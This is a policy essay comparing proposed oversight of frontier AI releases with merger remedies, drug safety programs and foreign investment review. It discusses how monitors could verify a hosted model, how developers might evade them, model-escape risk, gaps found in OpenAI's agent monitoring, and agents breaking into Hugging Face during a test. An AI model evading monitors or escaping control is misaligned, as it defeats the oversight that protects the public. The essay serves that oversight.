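Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would have to go to court to block a model. It could block one only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report.

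Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

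Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill requires the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He is partly right. The judge would have to examine the danger to decide whether it met the bill's threshold. But even after finding a risk of more than 50 deaths, the judge might refuse the order because many people relied on the model.

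No court had examined the evidence before the Commerce Department issued its June order, so Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. The company said the draft reflected policies it had publicly supported since June, and it later promised to revise the wording on state laws.

In American merger control, the government goes to court first, and a similar AI law would let a judge enter negotiated conditions as an order. But merger law also has a waiting period. Without one, a developer could release its model, or even publish the weights, before the judge ruled. A short automatic hold, followed by a prompt hearing, would reduce this danger and still protect developers from an arbitrary order.

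### Voluntary promises and state laws

Until Congress acts, much of what developers do before a release depends on their own promises. A developer that refused to give government testers early access to a model would not break any law. If the developer gave them access and they found a serious problem, it could still release the model unless a separate contract or statute prohibited the release.

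In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but called them "only voluntary". The signers are right that the promises are not legally binding, though they had an interest in stressing this because they wanted the government to set binding standards.

Developers can also change their own safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not, and it did not need anyone's permission to do so. Under a consent decree, the company would have had to ask a court to modify the terms, and the government could have opposed the request.

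A company may have good reasons to change such a policy. For example, pausing may not make the public safer if less careful competitors continue. But others can rely less on a promise that the company can change, because a developer is most likely to reconsider a pause when it has become expensive.

Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has more legal weight than a company's own pledge to pause, which may not be backed by any rule. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and can expect more requests for information. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed.

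#### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of what developers publish legally binding. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a framework promised outside testing before every major release and the developer skipped the tests, the state attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework.

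But under SB 53, the developer writes the framework. The law requires it to cover certain subjects, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the company must stop. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company would therefore break the law if it secretly ignored a promise to pause, but not if it openly withdrew the promise first.

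New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, takes much the same approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition, so the law does not let the state block a model's release on that ground.

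The fines are small compared with the value of a release. The model in the earlier bargaining example earned $5 million a day. If a promised test would delay its release by ten days, skipping the test would bring in $50 million before competitors caught up. A single $1 million fine would equal less than five hours of the model's revenue.

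## How compliance would be monitored and enforced

A fine does little to deter a developer from skipping a required test if nobody is likely to notice. Merger authorities face the same problem once a deal has closed and their staff have moved on to other cases. They often have an independent person or firm check compliance at the merged company's expense. The European Commission calls this person or firm a monitoring trustee, and the FTC calls it a monitor.

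### Monitoring trustees

Suppose the two supermarket chains have merged and have six months to sell the 40 stores. In the meantime, a monitoring trustee would typically make sure that the stores keep their staff and stock and that the merged chain doesn't look at their sales figures. The European Commission's *Best Practice Guidelines* explain two model texts for such cases, one for the companies' commitments and one for the trustee's contract.

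The European Commission (2003) drafted the contract as an agreement between the company and the trustee, but kept the power to approve both the trustee and the terms. If the contract is unclear, both sides must interpret it in light of the decision that cleared the merger, so the company can't use vague wording to narrow the trustee's duties.

The CMA's *Final Undertakings* for the 2025 merger of Vodafone and Three show how an appointment works. The companies had five working days to name at least two candidates and say which one they preferred. If the CMA rejected them, the companies had another five working days to name two more. If those failed too, the CMA would make its own choice, and the companies would have to appoint that person within two working days, so stalling would have lost them their say without preventing an appointment.

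The companies pay the trustee's fees and costs, on terms that must not compromise the trustee's independence. A trustee may not have a conflict of interest or acquire one later, unless the CMA accepts a way of resolving it. The CMA can require the companies to replace a trustee, and the outgoing trustee may have to stay until the successor has all the relevant information.

These rules deal with obvious conflicts, such as a trustee that also advises the company on its taxes. They do less about companies proposing the candidates, which gives an accounting firm that wants more of this work a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

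In the Vodafone case, the companies must supply whatever information the authority needs to monitor the remedy. The only exception is material that a court couldn't make them produce in a civil case, mainly confidential legal advice. FTC monitors usually work on similar terms. The company can ask the monitor to sign a confidentiality agreement, but the agreement can't restrict what the monitor tells the FTC.

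Companies also report on themselves. FTC orders usually require sworn reports every month or two until a divestiture is complete, and yearly reports afterward. The merged British company must send the CMA a signed compliance statement every year and report any breach within a week of learning about it, even if it is still investigating. Knowingly or recklessly giving the CMA false information is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. This gives executives a personal reason to be honest, but self-reporting doesn't catch problems that the company hasn't noticed.

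### Missed deadlines and complaints from rivals

If the merged chain hasn't sold the stores within six months, a second kind of trustee, the divestiture trustee, takes over. The European Commission's model commitments give this trustee the exclusive right to sell the business "at no minimum price". Stores worth $100 million might then sell for $60 million. The merged chain would lose the difference, so it has a good reason to find a buyer in time. The authority only has to prove that the deadline has passed, not that the company did anything wrong.

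In a merger case, a trustee can be appointed to sell a business that the company promised to sell but didn't. Nobody can sell a safety filter on a developer's behalf, but an AI condition could work in a similar way if a model's dangerous functions switched off on a set date unless officials had confirmed that the developer had done what it promised.

When a remedy gives rivals access to something, the rivals do much of the monitoring. If the merged chain overcharges a corner shop for supplies from its depot, the shopkeeper knows as soon as the invoice arrives. European access commitments often let the rival take a dispute to fast arbitration. The rival usually only has to show a plausible case, and the merged company must then prove that it complied. The Vodafone and Three undertakings provide a pool of independent adjudicators for disputes with virtual operators, which sell mobile service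 over another company's network.

Few people have the same reason to complain about a weak AI filter. Users whose dangerous requests get through will keep quiet, and a hospital whose systems they break into may never learn which model helped them. Outside researchers are the closest substitute. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards before the June order. A bounty for jailbreaks would give outside researchers a reason to look for such weaknesses.

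### Google and Fitbit

In December 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers. The Commission had been concerned that Google would use Fitbit's health data to strengthen its advertising business. Google promised not to use health and wellness data from the devices of users in the European Economic Area for its ads (European Commission, 2020). It also had to keep this data in a "data silo", technically separate from the data it uses for advertising. The commitments last ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising by up to ten more, according to EU Reporter.

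Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this arrangement "much closer to a structural remedy" than a simple promise, as Competition Policy International reported in 2021. *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, classed it as a behavioral remedy and predicted that it would need constant monitoring. Linklaters' description seems more accurate, because Google's own engineers have to preserve the separation every time they redesign the software around it. A silo is still harder to break than a bare promise, since engineers would have to change the system to do it.

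A trustee has to find out which employees and programs have permission to read the silo, and check the access records for anyone else getting in, because it can't verify compliance by looking at ads. The draft undertaking that Google offered to Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, called for "auditable technical and process controls". The ACCC rejected the undertaking in December 2020 because it doubted that it could monitor and enforce the terms effectively.

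A trustee could also create fake accounts for 1,000 runners with alarming heart rates and see whether they got more ads for heart medicine. This might expose a direct leak, but it probably wouldn't reveal whether Google had used the data to train a system that guesses people's health from their searches.

The trustee is the London branch of ING Bank, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*. A bank would presumably need outside specialists to inspect Google's systems. The trustee can see Google's records, facilities and technical information and speak to its staff, and it may share its reports with the Irish data protection authority. The Commission published the trustee's contact details so that outsiders could ask questions, but it does not appear to have published the trustee's reports or announced a breach. The public cannot tell whether Google has kept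 the data apart for almost six years or the trustee has missed something.

### Vodafone and Three

The merger of Vodafone's and Three's British businesses reduced the number of national mobile networks from four to three. The CMA expected this to harm customers unless the merged company improved its network. It therefore required the companies to combine their radio sites into one network, with a minimum number of upgraded sites within eight years. The minimum is confidential but lies between 25,000 and 30,000. The CMA also set interim targets after three and five years.

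The companies made this promise both to the CMA and as a condition of a license to use radio frequencies. The license gave Ofcom, the British communications regulator, its own power to enforce the promise. With two regulators able to enforce it, each might leave the work to the other. The CMA and Ofcom's *Joint statement regarding the respective roles of Ofcom and the CMA* reduces this risk by making Ofcom, which already tracks mobile networks, primarily responsible for monitoring and normally the first to enforce. The CMA keeps its own powers, and the two regulators meet every quarter.

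The trustee reports to the CMA every four months. Once a year, the merged company must list its sites, their locations and the equipment on them. The trustee then has a month to assess the company's progress and the reliability of the systems that produced the figures. An auditor can compare the list with the company's internal planning and inventory tools. If the figures still look doubtful, someone can inspect a mast in person.

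Early results look good, but they come mainly from the company. By February 2026, sharing masts had brought coverage to more than 16,500 square kilometers that had lacked it, according to Frontier Economics' *The Vodafone-Three Merger* (2026). Vodafone asked for this study, according to ISPreview. Vodafone (2026) announced in May that it had integrated the two networks' technology on more than 10,000 sites. Neither figure shows whether the company is on schedule, because letting customers use both sets of masts is much quicker than rebuilding the sites. The first binding target falls in 2028, but outsiders will struggle to check it because the CMA redacted the targets for years three and five in the published undertakings.

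In July 2026 Vodafone bought out its partner, CK Hutchison, which had owned 49% of the merged business (Mobile News' *Vodafone completes £4.3bn VodafoneThree buyout*). The undertakings bind CK Hutchison only while it has control, but they still bind Vodafone and the merged company, and any new controlling owner must accept them. Conditions on an AI model would need a similar clause, since a developer could sell the model or the whole company.

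### What an AI monitor could check

Once Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, has passed its safeguard tests and the public can use it, a monitor has to make sure the developer keeps to the terms.

#### The model and its safeguards

The test results mean little if the developer later serves a different model. When the testers finish, they can compute a fingerprint of the file that holds Heron's weights, which is a short code that changes if any weight changes. The monitor can compute it again on the developer's servers, and a mismatch shows that the developer has retrained or replaced the model.

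But a dishonest developer could show the monitor the right file and use a different one to answer the public's requests. Some chips can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, and this deception would be harder if every server that ran Heron used such chips. The fingerprint also leaves out everything around the model, including its filters and the tools it can use.

The monitor can also check for changes from outside, by sending the same few thousand questions to the public version and to a sealed copy of the tested one. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the monitor has to compare patterns across many answers. The monitor would notice a large change, but probably not a small one that affected only rare hacking requests.

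Repeating the safeguard tests is more useful, because it can reveal a weakness anywhere in the system. If the monitor gives Heron 300 new attack tasks each month and the true failure rate has risen to 2%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance is 78%, and at 0.1% it is 26%. Six monthly tests would raise the 26% to 83%, but by then criminals would have had six months to use the weakness. The tests also cover only the kinds of attack the monitor has thought of.

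A developer that recognized the monitor's accounts could apply a stricter filter to them. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Some of the monitor's tests should therefore come from ordinary accounts under other names. The developer will sometimes ban these accounts for attempted misuse, which is a sign that part of its safeguards works.

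#### Users, logs and updates

Heron's second group of users are security professionals who have proved their identity. Suppose there are 20,000 of them and the monitor checks the files of 200 at random. If the developer wrongly admitted 1% of the group, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it wrongly admitted 0.1%, the chance is 18%. An audit of this size can reveal careless vetting, but it will probably miss a handful of criminals. The monitor can also send in fake applications to see whether they get through. Neither method will catch an honest engineer who later starts selling access, because only the account's activity would reveal that.

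The monitor can check compliance using the developer's incident logs, which can show how quickly the developer blocked a jailbreak and whether a banned user keeps coming back. But a log of blocked requests contains only what the filter detected, so the monitor also needs a random sample of the conversations that the filter let through. Most of those conversations belong to innocent customers with a right to privacy.

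The systems that produce the logs can also have gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

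Developers update their models and filters often, and a full review of every change would delay urgent repairs. The Vodafone and Three undertakings address a similar problem by letting the CMA make minor changes to the technical targets if satellite technology develops, but the company has to show that the changes wouldn't make the network materially worse. Heron's developer could likewise report each update in advance and let the monitor run a short set of tests the same day. A full review would follow if Heron had become noticeably better at hacking, or its safeguards noticeably weaker.

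The monitor should compare each update with the last version that had a full review. If it used the previous version instead, and a 5% improvement were needed to trigger a review, ten updates of 4% each would make Heron 48% better at hacking without triggering one. Short tests can also miss abilities that appear only when the model gets new tools or works on a task for days.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

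Most of these checks require access to things that developers keep private. So far, outside evaluators have depended largely on the companies' permission, though the companies have been granting more access. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

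That fall, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company gave them equipment and office space. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have access to all of Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

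The evaluators examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check its main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in the report, was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a real safety concern, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't separate the two. METR had the right to disclose that there were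 redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable before METR's evaluators had reached a conclusion. A company under an FTC order would risk a penalty if it ended its monitor's inquiry this way. METR was not working for a regulator, so it could only tell the public what had happened.

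Even so, the access led to some criticism of Anthropic. After seeing the private version of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Voluntary access can therefore be valuable while the company tolerates unwelcome findings, but the evaluators acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect their future access to companies.

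### When a penalty deters

A monitor's findings matter to a company mainly because of what may follow. Suppose a breach would earn the company G, the penalty is F, and q is the chance that the authority detects the breach and makes the penalty stick. A company that cares only about money will comply if

qF > G

The FTC can seek a civil penalty for each day that a violation of its orders continues. In January 2025, it set the maximum at $53,088 a day, or about $19.4 million over a year.

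Suppose Heron earns $1.5 billion a year. The developer could raise this by 5%, or $75 million, by loosening the filter, because fewer harmless requests would fail. A penalty of $19.4 million would not deter the developer even if detection were certain, and a 50% chance of detection would reduce the expected penalty to $9.7 million. A court could impose more if it counted several violations a day, or less, since $53,088 is the maximum per violation.

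Faster detection would not make the daily penalty a deterrent. The breach brings in about $205,000 a day and the penalty is at most $53,088 a day, so the developer comes out ahead however long the breach lasts. Faster detection does help when the fine is fixed. If the monitor usually finds a breach within a month, the developer gains only about $6 million before it is caught, so a much smaller fine is enough to deter it.

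The table shows the fine needed to deter a year-long breach. The last column gives the length of a suspension that would cost the developer as much as the fine, at about $4.1 million a day.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Fine needed | Equivalent suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than $83 million | 21 days |
| 50% | More than $150 million | 37 days |
| 20% | More than $375 million | 92 days |
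| 5% | More than $1,500 million | More than a year |

The figures treat revenue as profit. A suspended developer would save the cost of running the model, but it might also lose customers permanently. A fine of $600 million, roughly the AI Act's maximum for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, would deter this breach if the chance of being caught and fined were above 12.5%.

Large penalties also give developers a reason to hide breaches, which lowers q. A lower fine for developers that report their own breaches can reduce this problem. Suppose the fine is $400 million if the monitor finds the breach and $100 million if the developer reports it first, and the monitor has a 50% chance of finding it. Keeping quiet then carries an expected fine of $200 million, so the developer does better by reporting. The $100 million fine is still more than the $75 million it gained from the breach,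 so it would have done better to comply.

The formula works less well for carelessness, because a developer that doesn't know its filter has failed isn't weighing a gain against a fine. The prospect of a fine may still persuade it to check more often.

### Suspending a model

Suspension stops the harm, an advantage the table leaves out. A developer can pay a fine and leave a weak filter running while it appeals. If officials suspend a hosted model, as the Commerce Department in effect did in June, criminals lose access the same day.

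Suspending Heron also cuts off its customers. A hospital might rely on it to find flaws in its own systems, and the more customers depend on the model, the less willing officials will be to suspend it. The Justice Department was similarly slow to seek a breakup of Live Nation. The developer knows this, and if it expects officials to suspend Heron in only one of every three proven cases, the 37-day suspension in the table would have to last 110 days to deter it equally well.

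A threat of partial suspension is more credible than a threat of full suspension. Officials could order the developer to send all hacking requests to a weaker model, or to stop accepting new customers until it repaired the filter. These measures would disrupt the public little, so a developer would expect officials to use them. Officials could reserve full suspension for a developer that refused to make repairs or lied to the monitor.

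Officials can also be wrong. If the monitor misreads a test and Heron is fully suspended, its developer loses about $4.1 million a day, so the developer needs an appeal that takes days rather than months. Suspension hardly works for open weights because the developer can't recall the copies, which leaves only a penalty against the developer.

### Paying the monitor and protecting secrets

A merger trustee depends on the merged company for its fee. METR avoids this, since it relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment. But it needed Anthropic's permission to enter the building. A government could remove both kinds of dependence by choosing the monitor, funding it through a fee on developers and guaranteeing its access by law. A team of 30 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or 1% of Heron's revenue.

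The Vodafone and Three undertakings offer a better model for handling trade secrets than the METR assessment. The merged company may remove sensitive details from its published annual report, but the CMA has to approve the cuts. Heron's monitor could write a full report for the government and a shorter one for the public, with officials settling any dispute about what to remove. The public report should leave out details such as instructions for a jailbreak that still works, but it should include the number of tests Heron failed. Without that number, the public would be in the same position as with Google and Fitbit.

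Finding the staff may be harder. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. Monitoring several developers all year would take many more people who understand frontier models, and the developers want to hire the same people. One member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A government could bar monitors from joining a developer for a year after an assessment, but it would then have to pay more to recruit them.

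Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI, which the evaluators used mostly to analyze data. A monitor with millions of log entries to check will probably also have to use AI to read some of them. It would be safer to use a competitor's model and have people check a sample of the results, since the developer's own model might miss the same things its filters miss.

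## Where the comparison between mergers and AI releases holds and fails

Nobody appears to have proposed merger remedies as a model for releasing AI systems. LawAI's 2024 legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* covers antitrust law and foreign investment review, but only as powers that officials might already have over AI companies. It lists both as less promising than export controls.

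*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes the nearest proposal. It would have Congress create an agency to review frontier models for 30 days before release and match its response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people who wanted to misuse it, the agency could limit it to fewer users and require more detailed logging. In an emergency, the agency could order temporary restrictions after a 72-hour review, but it would have to justify them in writing within 30 days.

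These responses resemble merger remedies, but Rasser says little about how the agency and a developer would agree on one. The argument for negotiating them is therefore a reconstruction from merger practice. It has five premises:

1. Officials can identify the harm before release.
2. Some condition would reduce the harm enough.
3. Officials can write the condition so that somebody can check compliance.
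4. They can stop a breach in time.
5. Negotiating conditions does better than a plain yes or no.

### Finding a harm and reducing it

The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test shows that testers can find a serious danger early. But testers find only the dangers they look for, and a general-purpose model can do thousands of things, whereas a competition authority knows which market to examine. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release, but not to prefer unconditional approval, which would release the same unnoticed danger without monitoring.

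Officials and developers can also agree about what a model did but disagree about how much it matters. After the June order against Anthropic, the Stanford security expert Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The jailbreak that led to the order would score low on the first point, because even Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. A shared scale would make negotiation easier. But Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI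 models, so a government should decide for itself which scores call for action.

Some evidence also suggests that conditions can reduce a known harm. In June Anthropic trained a new filter that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon had reported. The filter also stops more coding requests that are harmless, and Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model resist every jailbreak. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, acknowledges that a regulator may be unable to write conditions that are both attainable and comprehensive.

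The premise requires only that conditions reduce the harm enough, and officials can restrict access if a filter is too weak. For some models, though, no condition will be enough, so officials need the power to refuse a release. Without it, they would have to accept the developer's best offer. Officials would have very little to bargain with under a plan that OpenAI published in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would not allow a government test to block a release, and it would let the developer go ahead if the testers missed their deadline.

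### Checking compliance and stopping a breach

The terms for Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, show that officials can write a condition with a clear pass mark. Monthly attack tests can then show whether the developer still meets it. But a developer may learn which kinds of task the testers tend to use, so the testers have to keep changing them.

Officials can stop some breaches within a day, as the June order showed, but whether that is fast enough depends on the harm. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over the Zero Energy network. If a similar model's filter failed the day after a monthly test, a criminal could carry out about 45 attacks of that length in a row before the next test.

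Shutting off the model also does nothing about what people have already learned from it, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which remain just as dangerous. For harms like this, the safeguards have to work as soon as the model is released, and a right to suspend it later adds little. For harms that build up slowly, such as fraud, stopping a breach of the release conditions after a month may still prevent most of the damage.

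### Negotiation or a plain answer

Suppose an unrestricted release of Heron would bring the public $1,000 million in benefits and do $1,500 million of harm. Approving it without conditions would leave the public $500 million worse off, while refusing it would leave the public where it was. Conditions that worked would reduce the benefits to $800 million and the harm to $300 million, for a net gain of $500 million. The same reasoning justifies letting the two supermarket chains merge if they sell stores in 40 towns.

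But the conditions might fail. If they cut the benefits and did nothing about the harm, the public would lose $700 million. With a chance r that they work, releasing the model on conditions beats refusing it only if

500r > 700(1 − r)

so r has to be above about 58%. The evidence on conduct remedies is too thin to show whether conditions on AI models would do that well.

A refusal also need not be final. If officials publish their reasons, the developer can fix the model and apply again, which achieves some of what negotiation does without private talks. But repeated applications can take longer than negotiating. If each application takes 30 days, a developer that needs three attempts waits three months, while the two sides might settle the same points in one month of talks.

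Many critics of the 2026 negotiations object to how they took place. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use new models, with no law or process behind it. *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the government's voluntary review as backed by the threat of export controls. Developers also had to deal with several agencies that sometimes disagreed, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

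A statute with published criteria and deadlines would answer much of this criticism, but it would not keep out influence, as the Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement showed. Rasser replies that the existing system is easier to capture than an agency would be, citing the June shutdown, which followed a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary. This is a fair criticism of what happened in June, but it shows only that an agency could improve on a very poor process.

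### Open weights

Two of the premises fail for a model with downloadable weights. Nobody can stop a breach after publication, and most safeguards won't last. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* explains that users can sometimes remove them in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This shows that the refusal training was gone, though not that the instructions would work. The AI Security Institute says safeguards on open models can still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

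Even before merger law had a waiting period, a court could order a company to sell what it had bought, though often years too late. The comparison fails for an AI model released as a downloadable file, because no court can order the file's return once 100,000 people have copied it.

The two sides can still negotiate what happens before publication. Testers can remove the safeguards, retrain the model as an attacker would, and assess the remaining risk. The developer might then remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model again, publish a smaller version, or wait until defenders have repaired their systems. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which the evidence of safety determines how openly a developer may share a model. Officials should demand a larger margin of safety than for a hosted model, because they can't correct a mistake after publication.

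Refusing a release also has drawbacks. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in *Policy Approaches* (2024) that restricting open weights could slow research, including safety research, and drive investment and talent abroad.

### A similar model from abroad

The value of a condition depends on what people could use instead. Suppose criminals succeed in nine of every ten attacks with Heron, and in six of every ten with a foreign model that anyone can download. If they switch to the foreign model, keeping Heron from them prevents only three successful attacks in ten. If the foreign model is equally good, the restriction prevents none, but it still burdens Heron's honest customers. In Anthropic's tests in June, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit.

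Merger authorities make a similar comparison when they ask whether another grocer would open nearby. In both settings, companies have a reason to exaggerate the alternatives. If two developers released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could claim that its own did no additional harm because the other's was available. Officials can avoid this by applying the same conditions to both and counting only alternatives that are already available and about as cheap and reliable.

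Foreign models weaken the case for conditions meant to prevent misuse much more than the case for those meant to prevent accidents. A criminal will choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. But if a condition stops Heron from deleting its customers' files, those customers are safer whatever a Chinese developer does.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. Rasser worries about trade, because sudden shutdowns give customers another reason to switch to Chinese models, which are already cheaper. This concern supports making conditions predictable more than it supports having no conditions.

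Smaller countries have a harder time imposing conditions on AI releases. Britain's competition authority could change Microsoft's plans for Activision because Microsoft wanted to do business in Britain, but a developer that gives its weights away doesn't need British permission. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

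### Use inside the company

Delaying a merger also delays its harm, because the two companies keep competing until it closes. But an AI model can cause harm before its release, because the developer's own staff can already use it.

Some of the most serious incidents so far happened this way. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not working for customers. Thieves may also want an unreleased model more than a public one, because it is usually more capable. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats such theft as the main risk to American interests. A long negotiation could make matters worse, because the developer could use the model for months to speed up its own research while hospitals and software companies that might have used it for defense had to wait.

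A release condition takes effect too late to address risks that arise before release. A government would need a separate rule that applies once the developer finishes training a model, or first connects it to the company's own systems. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in British policy. In the United States, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

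Merger law has a similar measure, the hold-separate order. But such an order usually lasts a few months, and developers use their models internally all the time.

### Frequent updates

A merger closes once, but a developer might update a hosted model every three weeks, or about 17 times a year. If officials took 30 days to review each update, they would need 510 days to review a year of updates.

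One alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). For Heron, the condition would cover how the developer tests and approves updates, so officials would not have to approve each one. But a developer can follow a careful procedure and still approve a dangerous update, so Heron would still need an outside test whenever it became noticeably more dangerous.

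Officials who supervised a developer's testing procedures for years would clearly be regulating it, which is what Makan Delrahim wanted merger remedies to avoid.

### Abilities discovered after release

Suppose the government approves Heron in March with conditions about hacking. In June, researchers connect it to new laboratory software and find that it can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The developer could block this within days, but it may not want to, and it has not broken any of the conditions.

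Merger law is little help when a problem is discovered after approval. The European Commission might let two retailers merge on the condition that they sell stores in 40 towns. If prices then rose in a 41st town that the Commission had overlooked, it normally could not reopen its decision and require them to sell another store. Companies accept remedies partly to get this certainty. An AI developer would want it too, because investors will pay less for a model if officials can add new conditions at any time.

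Final terms are riskier for the public with AI releases than with mergers. If a merger remedy overlooks one town, the merged company's stores can raise prices only there, while a newly discovered AI ability is available to every user at once. The law should therefore let officials reopen the terms of a release, but only if they have new evidence of a serious danger and reply by a deadline. American drug law already lets officials add conditions after approval.

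### Required safety programs for drugs

Suppose a new drug treats a serious disease but destroys the liver of one patient in 5,000. The Food and Drug Administration could approve it on condition that the maker carry out a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. The strategy might include a guide for patients and a rule that pharmacies dispense the drug only after seeing recent blood test results. Congress gave the agency this power in 2007.

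The agency can require a REMS when it approves a drug, or later if new information about harm appears, the medical publisher Skyscape explains. That information can come from side-effect reports, post-approval studies or peer-reviewed research, according to the text of the statute at CustomsMobile. Under *21 U.S.C. § 355-1 Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, the maker must also assess within 18 months, and again within three years, whether the strategy is working. These rules deal with late discoveries much better than merger remedies do. RAPS's handbook *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* notes that adjusting a REMS is also easier than withdrawing a drug, which helps both the maker and the agency.

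An AI law could copy the power to add conditions but not the timetable, because Heron's conditions would have expired long before the first 18-month assessment. Drugs are also easier to study, because a liver blood test doesn't face attackers looking for ways around it, as an AI filter does. But in 2013 the FDA was still looking for better ways to assess drug safety programs.

### Security agreements with foreign investors

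The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It has 45 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate conditions with the companies or impose them. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. Its annual report for 2025 describes this process (CFIUS).

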